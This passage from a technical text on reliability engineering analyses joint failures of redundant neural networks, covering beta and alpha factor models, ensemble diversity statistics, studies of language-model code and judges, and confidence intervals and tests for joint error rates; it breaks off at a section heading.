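Gottschalk and colleagues also tested groups of five networks. Five letter classifiers, each wrong about 9% of the time, had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.67, and all five were wrong together on about 4% of images. If their errors were independent, this would happen on about 6 images in a million. A beta-factor model fitted to the pairs would predict about 6%, so the extra networks helped somewhat more than that model allows. In a second experiment, each network received an image of a three-dimensional digit from a different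 angle, as a crude stand-in for different sensors. These networks were individually much worse, with error rates of 18% to 30%, but their mean correlation was only 0.24, and all five failed together about 3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% under independence.

The alpha-factor model also assumes symmetry, meaning that every channel has the same failure rate and every pair is equally likely to fail together. Two camera networks and a radar network violate this assumption. O'Connor and Mosleh give a similar example with three pumps. Pumps 1 and 2 share a maintenance team and a room, pumps 1 and 3 share an installation procedure, and pumps 2 and 3 share none of these. O'Connor and Mosleh divide the failures by cause and, for each pair, count only the causes that the pair shares. With their illustrative data, α₂ is 0.039 for pumps 1 and 2, and 0.001 for pumps 1 and 3. For networks, training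 images and architecture could take the place of rooms and procedures, although deciding which of them caused a given error is harder.

Sparse data also cause difficulty. Troffaes and colleagues discuss a four-component system with 36 failure events, of which 35 involved one component and one involved two. The counting formula gives α₃ = α₄ = 0, which would mean triple and quadruple failures never happen. Bayesian analysts avoid these zeros by adding imaginary events that represent their prior beliefs. Adding one event of each kind gives α₄ = 1/40 = 0.025, while adding ten events in proportion to the expected frequencies in the example gives 0.05/46, or about 0.001. Troffaes and colleagues call this much variation "somewhat alarming".

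Nuclear analysts accept these difficulties because they have long records for single components and short ones for joint failures, and the alpha-factor model lets them combine the two. Developers of neural networks are in a better position because they can run all three networks on every test image and count all eight combinations of right and wrong, without assuming symmetry. The number of images that all three networks get wrong may still be zero or close to it.

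### Beta depends on the threshold and the operational profile

A detector usually gives each possible object a confidence score and reports those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms. Suppose that each of the 10,000 images contains one pedestrian and that the original table records misses at a middle threshold. Testing the same detectors at three thresholds might give these invented results:

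| Threshold | Missed by A only | Missed by B only | Missed by both | Conditional co-failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 200 | 80 | 0.29 |
| Middle | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Low | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0.75 |

At the low threshold, each detector finds most of the people it had narrowly missed, and the remaining misses are mainly people hidden from both, perhaps behind a van. Beta therefore nearly doubles, even though the car misses fewer pedestrians. Choosing the threshold with the lowest beta would mean choosing the one with the most joint misses.

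Beta can rise or fall as misses become rarer. If the two detectors' scores followed a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation below 1, the probability that one detector misses when the other does would fall towards zero. Engineers can check how beta changes by saving the scores from one joint test and recalculating the table at each threshold.

The operational profile also affects beta. In the first section's example, a detector missed 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 5.5% at night, and 10% of encounters happened at night. Suppose the second detector has the same rates, and that the 40 joint misses consist of 5 among 9,000 daytime encounters and 35 among 1,000 at night:

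| Share of encounters at night | p | p_AB | Conditional co-failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 0.06% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.40% | 0.40 |
| 30% | 2.0% | 1.09% | 0.54 |
| 100% | 5.5% | 3.50% | 0.64 |

The networks are identical in every row, but a fleet that drove only by day would have a beta of about 0.11, and one with 30% of its encounters at night would have a beta of about 0.54. A test set with the wrong share of night images would therefore give the wrong beta even if every label and count were correct.

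Gottschalk and colleagues found a similar dependence on the inputs in real test results. They sorted the test images into eight equal groups by the two networks' combined uncertainty, measured as the entropy of their output probabilities. For letter classifiers trained on the same data, φ was 1.0 in the most confident groups and about 0.45 in the least confident. For those trained on separate data, it fell from 1.0 to about 0.27. The value of 1.0 is probably based on very few errors, since networks are seldom wrong when they are confident. Mislabelled images could also produce it, because two networks that gave the right answer would both be marked wrong.

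## Ensemble diversity statistics and what they say about joint failure

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one answer, by a rule such as a majority vote. Machine-learning researchers call an ensemble diverse if its members tend to err on different inputs. Diversity has no agreed definition, so researchers have many statistics for summarising it from a table of the members' right and wrong answers. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compares ten. Researchers mostly use these statistics to choose the members of an ensemble or to explain why one works well. A safety engineer who finds such a statistic in a test report needs to know whether it gives the joint failure probability p_AB.

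### Five statistics for a pair of networks

Of N images, let a be the number that networks A and B both get right, b the number that only B gets wrong, c the number that only A gets wrong, and d the number that both get wrong. In the previous section's example table, a = 9,840, b = c = 60 and d = 40. The last column below gives the values for an altered table in which the 40 joint errors become correct answers, so d = 0 and a = 9,880.

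| Statistic | Formula | Example table | No joint errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | (b + c)/N | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Double fault | d/N | 0.004 | 0 |
| Yule's Q | (ad − bc)/(ad + bc) | 0.98 | −1 |
| Correlation φ | (ad − bc)/√[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] | 0.394 | −0.006 |
| Kappa κ | 2(ad − bc)/[(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)] | 0.394 | −0.006 |

Double fault is the observed joint error rate, so it estimates p_AB directly. Disagreement alone cannot support a safety claim. It is 0.012 in both columns, although the networks fail together on 40 images in one and on none in the other. It would still be 0.012 if both networks were wrong on 1,000 images and both right on 8,880.

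It becomes useful once the mean error rate ē of the two networks is known. The networks make b + c + 2d errors between them, so

double fault = ē − disagreement/2

which for the example table is 0.010 − 0.006 = 0.004. The same relation holds for averages over all the pairs in a larger ensemble, as follows from formulas that Tang, Suganthan and Yao (2006), in *An analysis of diversity measures*, derived for six of the ten statistics.

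Disagreement, Q, φ and κ are also risky to quote without an error rate, because they would not change if every right answer became wrong and every wrong answer became right. After that swap, the networks would fail together on 9,840 images, and double fault, the fifth pairwise statistic, would rise from 0.004 to 0.984.

Q compares the odds that B is wrong when A is wrong, 40 to 60, with the odds that B is wrong when A is right, 60 to 9,840. The ratio of these odds, R, is about 109, and Q = (R − 1)/(R + 1). Because errors are rare, even moderate overlap makes R large and Q close to 1. If the networks shared 20 of their 100 errors instead of 40, Q would still be 0.94, although a 1oo2 pair would fail half as often. Q is also 0.98 for the pair with unequal error rates in the previous section, where adding B removed only 20 of A's 100 failures.

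Kuncheva and Whitaker recommend Q, partly because it is easy to calculate and equals zero for independent classifiers. That was reasonable for their simulated classifiers, which were wrong 30% to 40% of the time. For networks that are wrong 1% of the time, Q shows the direction of the dependence but is a poor measure of its practical effect.

### Kappa on outcomes and kappa on labels

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

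κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

In the example, A and B are both right or both wrong on 98.8% of images. Two independent networks with the same error rates would agree in this sense on 0.99² + 0.01² = 98.02%, so κ = 0.0078/0.0198 = 0.394. This equals φ because the error rates are equal. When they differ, κ is closer to zero than φ is. For the unequal pair, κ is 0.25 and φ is 0.35. (Vision researchers also call this version of kappa error consistency.)

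Another kappa measures whether the networks choose the same labels, correct or not. Kuncheva's *A Bound on Kappa-Error Diagrams for Analysis of Classifier Ensembles* distinguishes the two and uses the version based on right and wrong outcomes. Papers often call either one "kappa", although their values can be very different.

Suppose the images belong to ten classes and each network uses all ten labels equally often, so that chance agreement is 10%. Suppose also, as in the earlier discussion of identical errors, that the networks choose the same wrong label on 25 of their 40 joint errors. They then agree on 9,865 labels, and the label kappa is (0.9865 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.985, compared with an outcome kappa of 0.394. If both networks instead classified those 40 images correctly, the label kappa would rise to 0.987, indicating slightly less diversity even though the networks would no longer fail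 together.

Label kappa has the practical advantage that engineers can calculate it from unlabelled field recordings. But most of the agreement it measures comes from images that both networks get right, so it cannot replace a count of joint errors.

### The lower bound on kappa

Outcome kappa can reach −1 only if both networks are wrong half the time. For accurate networks, its lowest possible value is just below zero. To see why, take two networks with the same error rate e and disagreement D. Their kappa is

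κ = 1 − D/[2e(1 − e)]

Kappa is therefore lowest when disagreement is highest. If e is at most 0.5, disagreement is highest when the networks never fail together, because each of their errors then counts as a disagreement and D = 2e. Substituting this gives

κ_min = 1 − 1/(1 − e)

Kuncheva derived this bound, and showed that unequal error rates with the same mean can only raise kappa. The table shows how the bound changes with accuracy, and what two values of kappa mean for joint failure:

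| Error rate e | Lowest possible κ | p_AB if κ = 0 | p_AB if κ = 0.394 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | 0.01% | 0.40% |
| 10% | −0.11 | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| 30% | −0.43 | 9.0% | 17.3% |
| 50% | −1.00 | 25.0% | 34.9% |

Comparing kappas between pairs of networks with different accuracies can therefore mislead. In the altered table at the start of this section, the networks never fail together, yet their kappa is only −0.006, the lowest value possible at an error rate of 0.6%. Two networks that each have an error rate of 30% and a kappa of −0.2 look more diverse, but they fail together on 4.8% of images.

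Researchers often plot kappa against mean error, with one point for each pair of classifiers. Kuncheva made such plots for five methods of building ensembles on 31 data sets. The points usually lay far from the bound, so pairs with fewer joint errors were possible in principle. But a pair on the bound would need equal error rates and no shared errors, which Kuncheva considers unlikely in real data and hard to engineer. In the same plots, and in 1,000 simulated ensembles of three classifiers, the members' accuracy mattered more to the majority vote than their diversity.

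### Statistics for three or more networks

The other six statistics in Kuncheva and Whitaker's collection describe a whole ensemble at once. For each image, let l be the number of the L networks that are wrong. Then:

- Vote entropy (E) is the average over images of min(l, L − l), divided by its largest possible value, which is L/2 rounded down. It is highest when the networks split evenly.
- Kohavi-Wolpert variance (KW) is the average of l(L − l)/L².
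- Interrater agreement is a kappa for the whole group, 1 − L × KW/[(L − 1)ē(1 − ē)].
- The difficulty measure (θ) is the variance of l/L across images. It is high when the same images defeat every network.
- Generalized diversity (GD) is 1 − p(2)/p(1), where p(1) is the probability that a randomly chosen network fails on a random image, and p(2) is the probability that two randomly chosen networks both do.
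- Coincident failure diversity (CFD) is the average of (L − l)/(L − 1) over only those images on which at least one network fails.

With two networks, GD is one minus the counting estimator of beta, and CFD is the α₁ of the alpha-factor model. For the example table, GD is 0.60 and CFD is 0.75.

With three networks, most of the six cannot tell whether all three fail together. The previous section gave three test results with the same pairwise tables but with 0, 20 or 40 images on which all three networks fail. Their statistics are as follows:

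| Statistic | All three fail on 0 | All three fail on 20 | All three fail on 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote entropy | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Kohavi-Wolpert variance | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Interrater agreement | 0.394 | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| Difficulty measure | 0.0059 | 0.0059 | 0.0059 |
| Generalized diversity | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Coincident failure diversity | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Only CFD changes. It rises, which supposedly means more diversity. This is misleading for a 1oo3 system, whose failures increase from 0 to 40, but correct for a 2oo3 system, whose failures fall from 120 to 40. An engineer cannot interpret CFD without knowing the voting rule.

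Tang and colleagues explain why so many of these statistics vary together. If l of the L networks fail on an image, then both networks fail in l(l − 1)/2 pairs and exactly one fails in l(L − l) pairs. Any statistic that depends only on these pair counts therefore depends only on the mean error rate and the sum of l² over all images. Disagreement, double fault, KW, interrater agreement, GD and the difficulty measure are all of this kind. In each of the three test results above, l adds up to 300 and l² to 540, so each of these six statistics has the same value in all three. Vote entropy also depends only on pair counts when there are three networks. With more than three it does not, but it still gives a score of zero both to images that every network gets wrong and to images that every network gets right.

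Tang and colleagues also looked at the margin, which for a majority vote is the share of networks that are right minus the share that are wrong. Theory links a larger minimum margin on the training data to better performance on new data. The minimum margin depends only on the image that the most networks get wrong, but the diversity statistics depend on a sum over all images, so a smaller sum of l² does not guarantee a larger minimum margin. Tang and colleagues found that, for a fixed mean accuracy, the six statistics reach their best value only if the same number of networks fail on every image. This is usually impossible. For example, if three networks are each wrong on 1% of the images, 0.03 networks would have to fail on each image.

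The counts used to compute these statistics still contain the information that the statistics lose. In a histogram of l, the height of the bar at l = L is the number of images on which every network fails. A report on a redundant system can include that histogram.

### Diversity and ensemble accuracy

Kuncheva and Whitaker wanted to know whether diversity predicts how well an ensemble performs. They ran four experiments and calculated rank correlations, which measure whether two quantities rise and fall together without requiring a straight-line relationship. The table gives the correlations without their signs, because for some statistics a low value means more diversity:

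| Experiment | Number of ensembles | Correlation with ensemble accuracy or improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers from 3, 5 or 9 classifiers, with all pairs about equally dependent | Up to 315 for each of six settings | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Every possible result for three classifiers that are each right on 18 of 30 objects | 563 | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| Three classifiers trained on different measurements of breast tumours | 14,700 | 0.17 to 0.38 for majority vote |
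| Nine classifiers, trained on random samples or generated at random, on two data sets | 500 for each of six settings | 0.08 to 0.30 on average |

The relationship was almost perfect in the simulation because Kuncheva and Whitaker generated the answers so that every pair had about the same dependence. The correlation fell in the second experiment, which removed that restriction but kept the accuracies equal, and it nearly disappeared with real classifiers. Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that it was unclear whether diversity measures had any practical value for designing ensembles.

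In one ensemble from the second experiment, the voting rule determines whether combining the classifiers helps. The three classifiers have slightly negative correlations on average, which should help, but the majority vote is right on only 17 of the 30 objects, one fewer than each classifier alone. However, at least one classifier is right on every object, so the ensemble would have a perfect score if one correct answer were enough, as in a 1oo3 pedestrian detector.

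Joint failures are still worth measuring despite the weak link, because double fault equals the failure rate in a 1oo2 system. The experiments concern the accuracy of a vote, which depends on more than the average dependence between pairs. Double fault still did comparatively well, and in the fourth experiment its correlation with majority-vote accuracy reached −0.95 for one set of neural networks. Shipp and Kuncheva (2002), in *Relationships between combination methods and measures of diversity in combining classifiers*, also compared ten statistics and found a reasonable correlation with majority voting only for double fault and the difficulty measure. This did not surprise them, since both are indirectly connected with accuracy.

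The choice of outcome also matters, because an ensemble can improve greatly on the best single classifier and still fail often. In the breast-tumour experiment, double fault had a correlation of +0.18 with this improvement, so ensembles with more shared errors tended to improve slightly more. Perhaps the weaker ensembles had more room to improve.

Selecting classifiers for diversity can increase an ensemble's error. Tang and colleagues trained 300 support vector machine classifiers on each of 11 data sets. They started each ensemble with the most accurate classifier, then added 149 more, each time choosing the one that gave the most diverse result by one of the six statistics. On the heart data, the ensembles chosen by disagreement were wrong on 26.2% of test cases, compared with 16.5% for those chosen by double fault and 16.4% for a single classifier. Double fault gave a lower error than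 disagreement on ten of the 11 data sets. This makes sense because maximising disagreement favours classifiers that are wrong where the others are right.

The problem persists with newer classifiers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020) report in *Promoting High Diversity Ensemble Learning with EnsembleBench* that, in their earlier work, the ensemble with the best kappa sometimes did no better than one picked at random. They also tested all 247 possible ensembles drawn from eight models on three small data sets. Only 15% to 29% of the ensembles were at least as accurate as their best member.

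### Correcting for accuracy in generated programs

Researchers are now asking the same questions about programs written by language models. In N-version programming, developers write several programs to the same specification and combine their outputs by a vote. Language models reduce the work of writing the extra programs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether model-written programs fail independently, using 12 models, 224 programming problems, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

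Weak programs fail many tests, so they share some failures by chance. To correct for this, Nogueira and colleagues compare the observed number of shared failures, O, with the number expected if each program's failures fell on random tests. If programs i and j fail F_i and F_j of T tests, the expected number is E = F_i F_j/T. Their score is

Z = (O − E)/√V, where V = F_i F_j (T − F_i)(T − F_j)/[T²(T − 1)]

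V is the variance of the overlap under the same assumption. For the image example, E = 1, V = 0.98 and Z = 39.4.

The average Z score for pairs of programs was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures are more closely aligned on edge cases. But Z equals φ√(T − 1), so it increases with the number of tests, T, even if the correlation, φ, stays the same. Each problem had 10 ordinary tests and an average of 20.6 edge cases. Dividing by √(T − 1) gives correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77, a much smaller difference. φ is therefore better than Z for comparing the strength of dependence between test suites of different sizes, though Z is useful for detecting dependence.

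Nogueira and colleagues also introduced redundancy effectiveness, which is the share of the theoretical benefit of voting that a group of programs actually achieves:

effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single)/(R_indep − R_single)

R_single is the average reliability of the individual programs, R_vote is the reliability of their majority vote, and R_indep is the reliability the vote would have if the programs failed independently. A program or a vote counts as correct on a problem only if it passes every test.

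Suppose three programs each fail one of ten tests. None passes all ten, so R_single = 0. If their failures were independent, the majority vote would pass a given test with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, and all ten with probability 0.972¹⁰ = 0.75. If all three fail the same test, the vote fails it too and the effectiveness is 0. If they fail three different tests, the vote passes all ten and the effectiveness is 1/0.75 = 1.33. A single group can give extreme values like these, or a denominator near zero, so Nogueira and colleagues sum the numerators and denominators over many groups before dividing.

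The overall results were modest. Average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. The effectiveness depended mainly on whether the programs came from the same model:

| Programs in the vote | All groups | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Changing the programming language helped less, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. The most effective pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. Programs that fail independently are of little use if one of the available models is better than the vote. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, had a reliability of 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone had 0.98.

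Effectiveness can also make a pair look better than it is. For a 1oo2 pair whose members each fail with probability p, the same definition gives (p − p_AB)/(p − p²), or 1 − φ. The example pair fails 40 times as often as an independent pair would, but its score of 0.61 suggests that it achieves most of the benefit of redundancy.

Low overlap between failures on one test set may not mean that the underlying faults differ. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem about connected areas of a grid, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most had the same root cause, which was that they relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignored how its values were arranged. A different set of tests could have made many of them fail together. The study used competition problems and left out the largest models of its time,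 so its figures may not apply to other software or newer models.

### Which statistics give the joint failure probability

For two networks, a reader can convert most of these statistics into p_AB if the report also gives each network's error rate. For larger groups, the best a reader can recover is the average p_AB over all pairs.

| Statistic | Question | Use for p_AB |
|---|---|---|
| Double fault | How often are both networks wrong? | Estimates it directly |
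| Disagreement | How often is exactly one network wrong? | None alone; gives p_AB with the mean error rate |
| Q | How much do the odds of B failing change when A fails? | Shows the direction of dependence; gives p_AB only with both error rates |
| φ and outcome κ | How far does the overlap in errors depart from chance? | Either gives p_AB with both error rates |
| Label κ | How often do the networks choose the same label, beyond chance? | Cannot give p_AB |
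| Kohavi-Wolpert variance, interrater agreement, difficulty measure | How much do the networks' outcomes vary on the same input? | Each gives the average over pairs with the mean error rate |
| Generalized diversity | If one network fails, how likely is another to be right? | Gives the average over pairs with the mean error rate |
| Vote entropy | How evenly do the networks split between right and wrong? | As for disagreement with two or three networks; cannot give p_AB with more |
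| Coincident failure diversity | When at least one network fails, how many of the others are right? | For two networks, gives p_AB with the share of inputs on which either fails |
| Co-failure score Z | How many standard deviations is the overlap above chance? | Gives φ when divided by √(T − 1), and then p_AB with both error rates |
| Redundancy effectiveness | What share of the benefit expected under independence does voting achieve? | For an equal 1oo2 pair, gives p_AB with p; cannot give it for a majority vote |

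## Confidence intervals and significance tests for joint errors

The example table shows 40 joint errors in 10,000 images, but another sample of the same size might contain 33 or 48, so the joint failure rate of 0.40% is an estimate. A confidence interval puts a range around that estimate. If engineers repeated the test many times and computed a 95% interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The share that actually contain it is the method's coverage.

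André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies seeking approval for AI-enabled medical devices to provide confidence intervals. They also warn that a narrow interval with poor coverage leads to overconfidence.

The calculations below assume that the test images are independent and that every label is correct. Repeated scenes and wrong labels break these assumptions and can make the results much less certain than the intervals indicate.

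### The exact interval for the joint failure rate

If each of N independent images causes a joint failure with probability p_AB, the number of joint failures, k, has a binomial distribution. Clopper and Pearson published the standard exact interval for this case in 1934. Its 95% limits are as follows:

- The lower limit is the value of p_AB at which k or more joint failures would have a probability of 2.5%. It equals the 2.5% quantile of a Beta(k, N − k + 1) distribution.
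- The upper limit is the value of p_AB at which k or fewer joint failures would have a probability of 2.5%. It equals the 97.5% quantile of a Beta(k + 1, N − k) distribution.

For 40 joint failures in 10,000 images, the interval runs from 0.29% to 0.54%. The rate expected under independence, 0.01%, is far below it.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the same method on large groups of language models. The table shows how often every model in a group answered the same question wrongly. (Chen calls this rate β, but it is not a beta factor.)

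| Task | Questions | All models wrong | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 330 | 17 | 5.2% | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 | 7.9% | 2.6% to 17.6% |
| Graduate science, free response | 79 | 10 | 12.7% | 6.2% to 22.0% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 3% |

With only five events, the limits for programming differ by a factor of almost seven. Chen uses the lower limit to cap the accuracy of any voting or routing system, because no such system can pick a right answer when every model is wrong. For mathematics, the cap is 97.0%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. A safety engineer needs the upper limit, at which all 67 models fail together on 8.1% of questions.

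### When the test finds no joint failures

With k = 0, the lower limit is zero and only the upper limit matters. N images without a joint failure have a probability of (1 − p_AB)^N, and the 95% upper limit is the value of p_AB at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p_AB)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p_AB) = −3.00. For small p_AB, ln(1 − p_AB) is very close to −p_AB, so

p_AB ≈ 3/N

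Gottschalk and colleagues derive the same bound and show that the numerator rises from 3 to 9.2 at 99.99% confidence. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% for the upper side, which raises the upper limit to 3.7/N. Chen's limit for 0 out of 130 is therefore about 3% rather than 2.3%.

For 10,000 images with no joint failures, the upper bound of 3/N is 0.03%. This is above the 0.01% expected if the example networks were independent, so a test of this size could not confirm a joint failure rate that low, even with no joint failures. Confirming it would take 30,000 images without a joint failure. The bound rises to 4.7/N with one joint failure, 6.3/N with two and 10.5/N with five, so the same claim would need 47,000, 63,000 or 105,000 images.

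Engineers should set the number of test images in advance. If they keep adding images until the bound meets the target, an unsafe pair has more than a 5% chance of passing.

### The interval for the conditional co-failure probability

Among the 100 images that A gets wrong, B is wrong on 40. This is also a binomial proportion, and its exact 95% interval is 0.30 to 0.50. The 9,900 images that A gets right do not enter the calculation, so the precision depends on the number of failures and not on the size of the test set:

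| A's failures | B also fails | 95% interval | Images needed if A fails on 1% | Images needed if A fails on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.12 to 0.74 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 400 | 160 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.37 to 0.43 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

A network that fails a tenth as often therefore needs ten times as many images for the same precision. The reciprocals of the limits give an interval for the benefit of redundancy. In the example, adding B reduces A's failures by a factor of 2.5, with an interval from 2.0 to 3.3.

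### Equal error rates and independent errors

A test of whether two networks have the same error rate is easy to confuse with a test of whether their errors are independent, because both use the same two-by-two table.

McNemar's test compares the error rates. Joint errors add equally to both networks' totals, so only the images on which exactly one network is wrong can reveal a difference. If b is the number that only B gets wrong and c the number that only A gets wrong, the test statistic is

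(b − c)²/(b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the example table, b and c are both 60, so the statistic is 0 and there is no sign that the networks' error rates differ. It would be 0 whether the networks failed together on no images or on 1,000. For the earlier pair with 100 and 500 errors, the statistic is 400²/440 = 364. This is overwhelming evidence that A is better than B, but it doesn't show how often they fail together.

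To test independence, an engineer compares the observed number of joint errors, here 40, with the 1 expected by chance. The chi-squared statistic for a two-by-two table is Nφ², which here equals 10,000 × 0.394² = 1,552, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84.

The chi-squared test is an approximation, and the usual advice is to avoid it when any expected count is below about 5. Fisher's exact test avoids this problem by keeping each network's total errors fixed and calculating the exact probability of each number of joint errors if A's 100 errors and B's 100 errors fell on random images. The probability of 40 or more is below 10⁻⁵⁰. The choice of test matters more in borderline cases. With 3 joint errors, the chi-squared statistic is 4.08, which is just significant at the 5% level, but Fisher's test gives a probability of 7.8%, which is not. With 4 joint errors, Fisher's test gives 1.8%, which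 is significant.

Gottschalk and colleagues ran chi-squared tests on pairs of image classifiers and rejected independence for every pair. They had about 65,600 test images of letters, so any φ above roughly 0.008 would have been significant. The tests therefore established that the errors were dependent, and the strength of that dependence is given by the measured correlations, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.71.

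Larger groups can show equally clear dependence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes nine language models that judged the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than 1 expected under independence. The exact confidence interval for this 5.1% joint error rate is 3.8% to 6.7%.

### Power and equivalence tests

If the example test had found 3 joint errors instead of 40, Fisher's test would not reject independence, even though 3 is three times the expected number. A non-significant result is evidence of independence only if the significance test had high power, meaning a good chance of detecting dependence.

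When both networks fail on 1% of images, the expected number of joint errors is N(0.0001 + 0.0099φ). With 10,000 images this is 1 + 99φ, and the test rejects independence if there are 4 or more. With 100,000 images, independent networks would have 10 joint errors on average, and the test rejects at 16 or more. Treating the number of joint errors as a Poisson variable gives these approximate probabilities of rejection:

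| True φ | Joint failures relative to independence | 10,000 images | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 14% | 84% |
| 0.02 | 3.0 | 35% | over 99% |
| 0.05 | 6.0 | 84% | over 99% |
| 0.10 | 10.9 | 99% | over 99% |

If φ is 0.02, the two networks fail together three times as often as independent networks would, but a significance test on 10,000 images fails to detect this about two times in three. With that many images, the test can never detect that the networks tend to fail on different images, because even independent networks would have no joint errors 36% of the time.

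An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the networks are too dependent. Engineers choose the largest joint failure rate they would accept and reject that assumption only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for the rate is below that value.

Suppose the highest acceptable joint failure rate is 0.02%, twice the rate under independence. A test of 10,000 images cannot be passed, because its upper confidence limit is 0.03% even with no joint failures. A test of 15,000 images is passed if there are no joint failures, but independent networks would have none only 22% of the time. With 100,000 images, up to 12 joint failures are acceptable, and independent networks would pass about 79% of the time.

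Gottschalk and colleagues do a similar calculation for φ. They ask how many images it takes to show that φ is no larger than p, so that dependence at most roughly doubles the joint failure rate. In the best case, where the measured correlation is exactly zero, its standard error is about 1/√N, so

N ≈ z²/p²

where z is the normal quantile for the chosen confidence level. The values they give for z² run from 2.7 to 13.8, which are one-sided values although their formula is two-sided. With p = 0.01, a z² of 2.7 gives 27,000 images, and the two-sided 95% value of 3.84 gives 38,000. Both are close to the 30,000 failure-free images that would directly show a joint failure rate below p², and a limit on p_AB is closer to what a safety requirement demands.

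### Intervals for phi, kappa and beta

Naseri and Zio's counting estimator of beta, 2n₂/(n₁ + 2n₂), has a simple exact interval. In the example, both networks fail on 40 of the 160 images where at least one fails, which gives a binomial proportion α₂ of 0.25 with an interval of 0.185 to 0.324. Converting both limits with β = 2α₂/(1 + α₂) gives an interval for β of 0.31 to 0.49. This is slightly narrower than the interval for the conditional probability because it uses the failures of both networks. Like the estimator, it is meant for channels with equal failure rates.

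No such shortcut exists for φ or kappa. A common alternative is the delta method, which works out how much a statistic changes when each count changes slightly, and combines this with the sampling variance of the counts. For β, with rare errors, the steps are as follows:

1. Each extra joint error raises β by about 2n₁/(n₁ + 2n₂)² = 240/40,000 = 0.006.
2. Each extra single error lowers β by about 2n₂/(n₁ + 2n₂)² = 80/40,000 = 0.002.
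3. The variance of a rare count is about equal to the count itself, so the variance of β is about 0.006² × 40 + 0.002² × 120 = 0.00192.
4. The standard error is √0.00192 = 0.044, and the 95% interval is 0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.044, or 0.31 to 0.49.

Itaya, Tamura and colleagues apply the delta method to φ in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024). Their coefficient compares a classifier's predictions with the true labels, but the formula is the same for the failures of two channels. They also try Fisher's z transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that the estimate's distribution is closer to normal. In the example, the interval is 0.31 to 0.48 without the transformation and 0.30 to 0.48 with it.

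Textbooks often give the variance of a transformed correlation as 1/(N − 3). That formula holds for normally distributed data, but not for right-or-wrong answers with a non-zero φ. In the example, it would give an interval of 0.38 to 0.41, about a fifth of the correct width. When Itaya and colleagues simulated a coefficient of 0.8 with one class making up 10% of cases, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 58% of the time, even with 10,000 cases.

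The bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a formula. A program draws 10,000 images from the test set with replacement, keeping A's and B's results for each image together, and recalculates the statistic. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the values as the interval. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of panels of language-model judges, uses 2,000 bootstrap samples and applies every method to the same resampled items, so that differences between methods do not come from testing them on different items.

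The bootstrap is a common way to get confidence intervals for kappa on right and wrong outcomes. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) notes that Cohen's original interval for kappa was wrong, and uses simulation instead. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, provide a bootstrap interval and a test against independence. They also interpret kappa as a rate of copying. For classifiers A and B with the same accuracy, a kappa of 0.394 would result if B copied A's outcome on 39.4% of images and was right or wrong independently on the rest. Engineers can use this model to simulate a test before collecting images and see how wide the interval would be.

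One Bayesian model can give intervals for all these statistics. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes it for the two-by-two table of a single classifier's predictions, and it works equally well for the failures of two networks. The model gives the four cell probabilities a uniform prior, Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1), which is like adding one imaginary image to each cell. After the example test, the posterior distribution is Dirichlet(9841, 61, 61, 41). A program draws thousands of sets of probabilities from it, calculates φ, κ or β for each set, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the conditional co-failure probability, the interval is 0.31 to 0.50. The choice of prior has little effect here but can have a large effect when a count is close to zero.

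### Few or no joint errors

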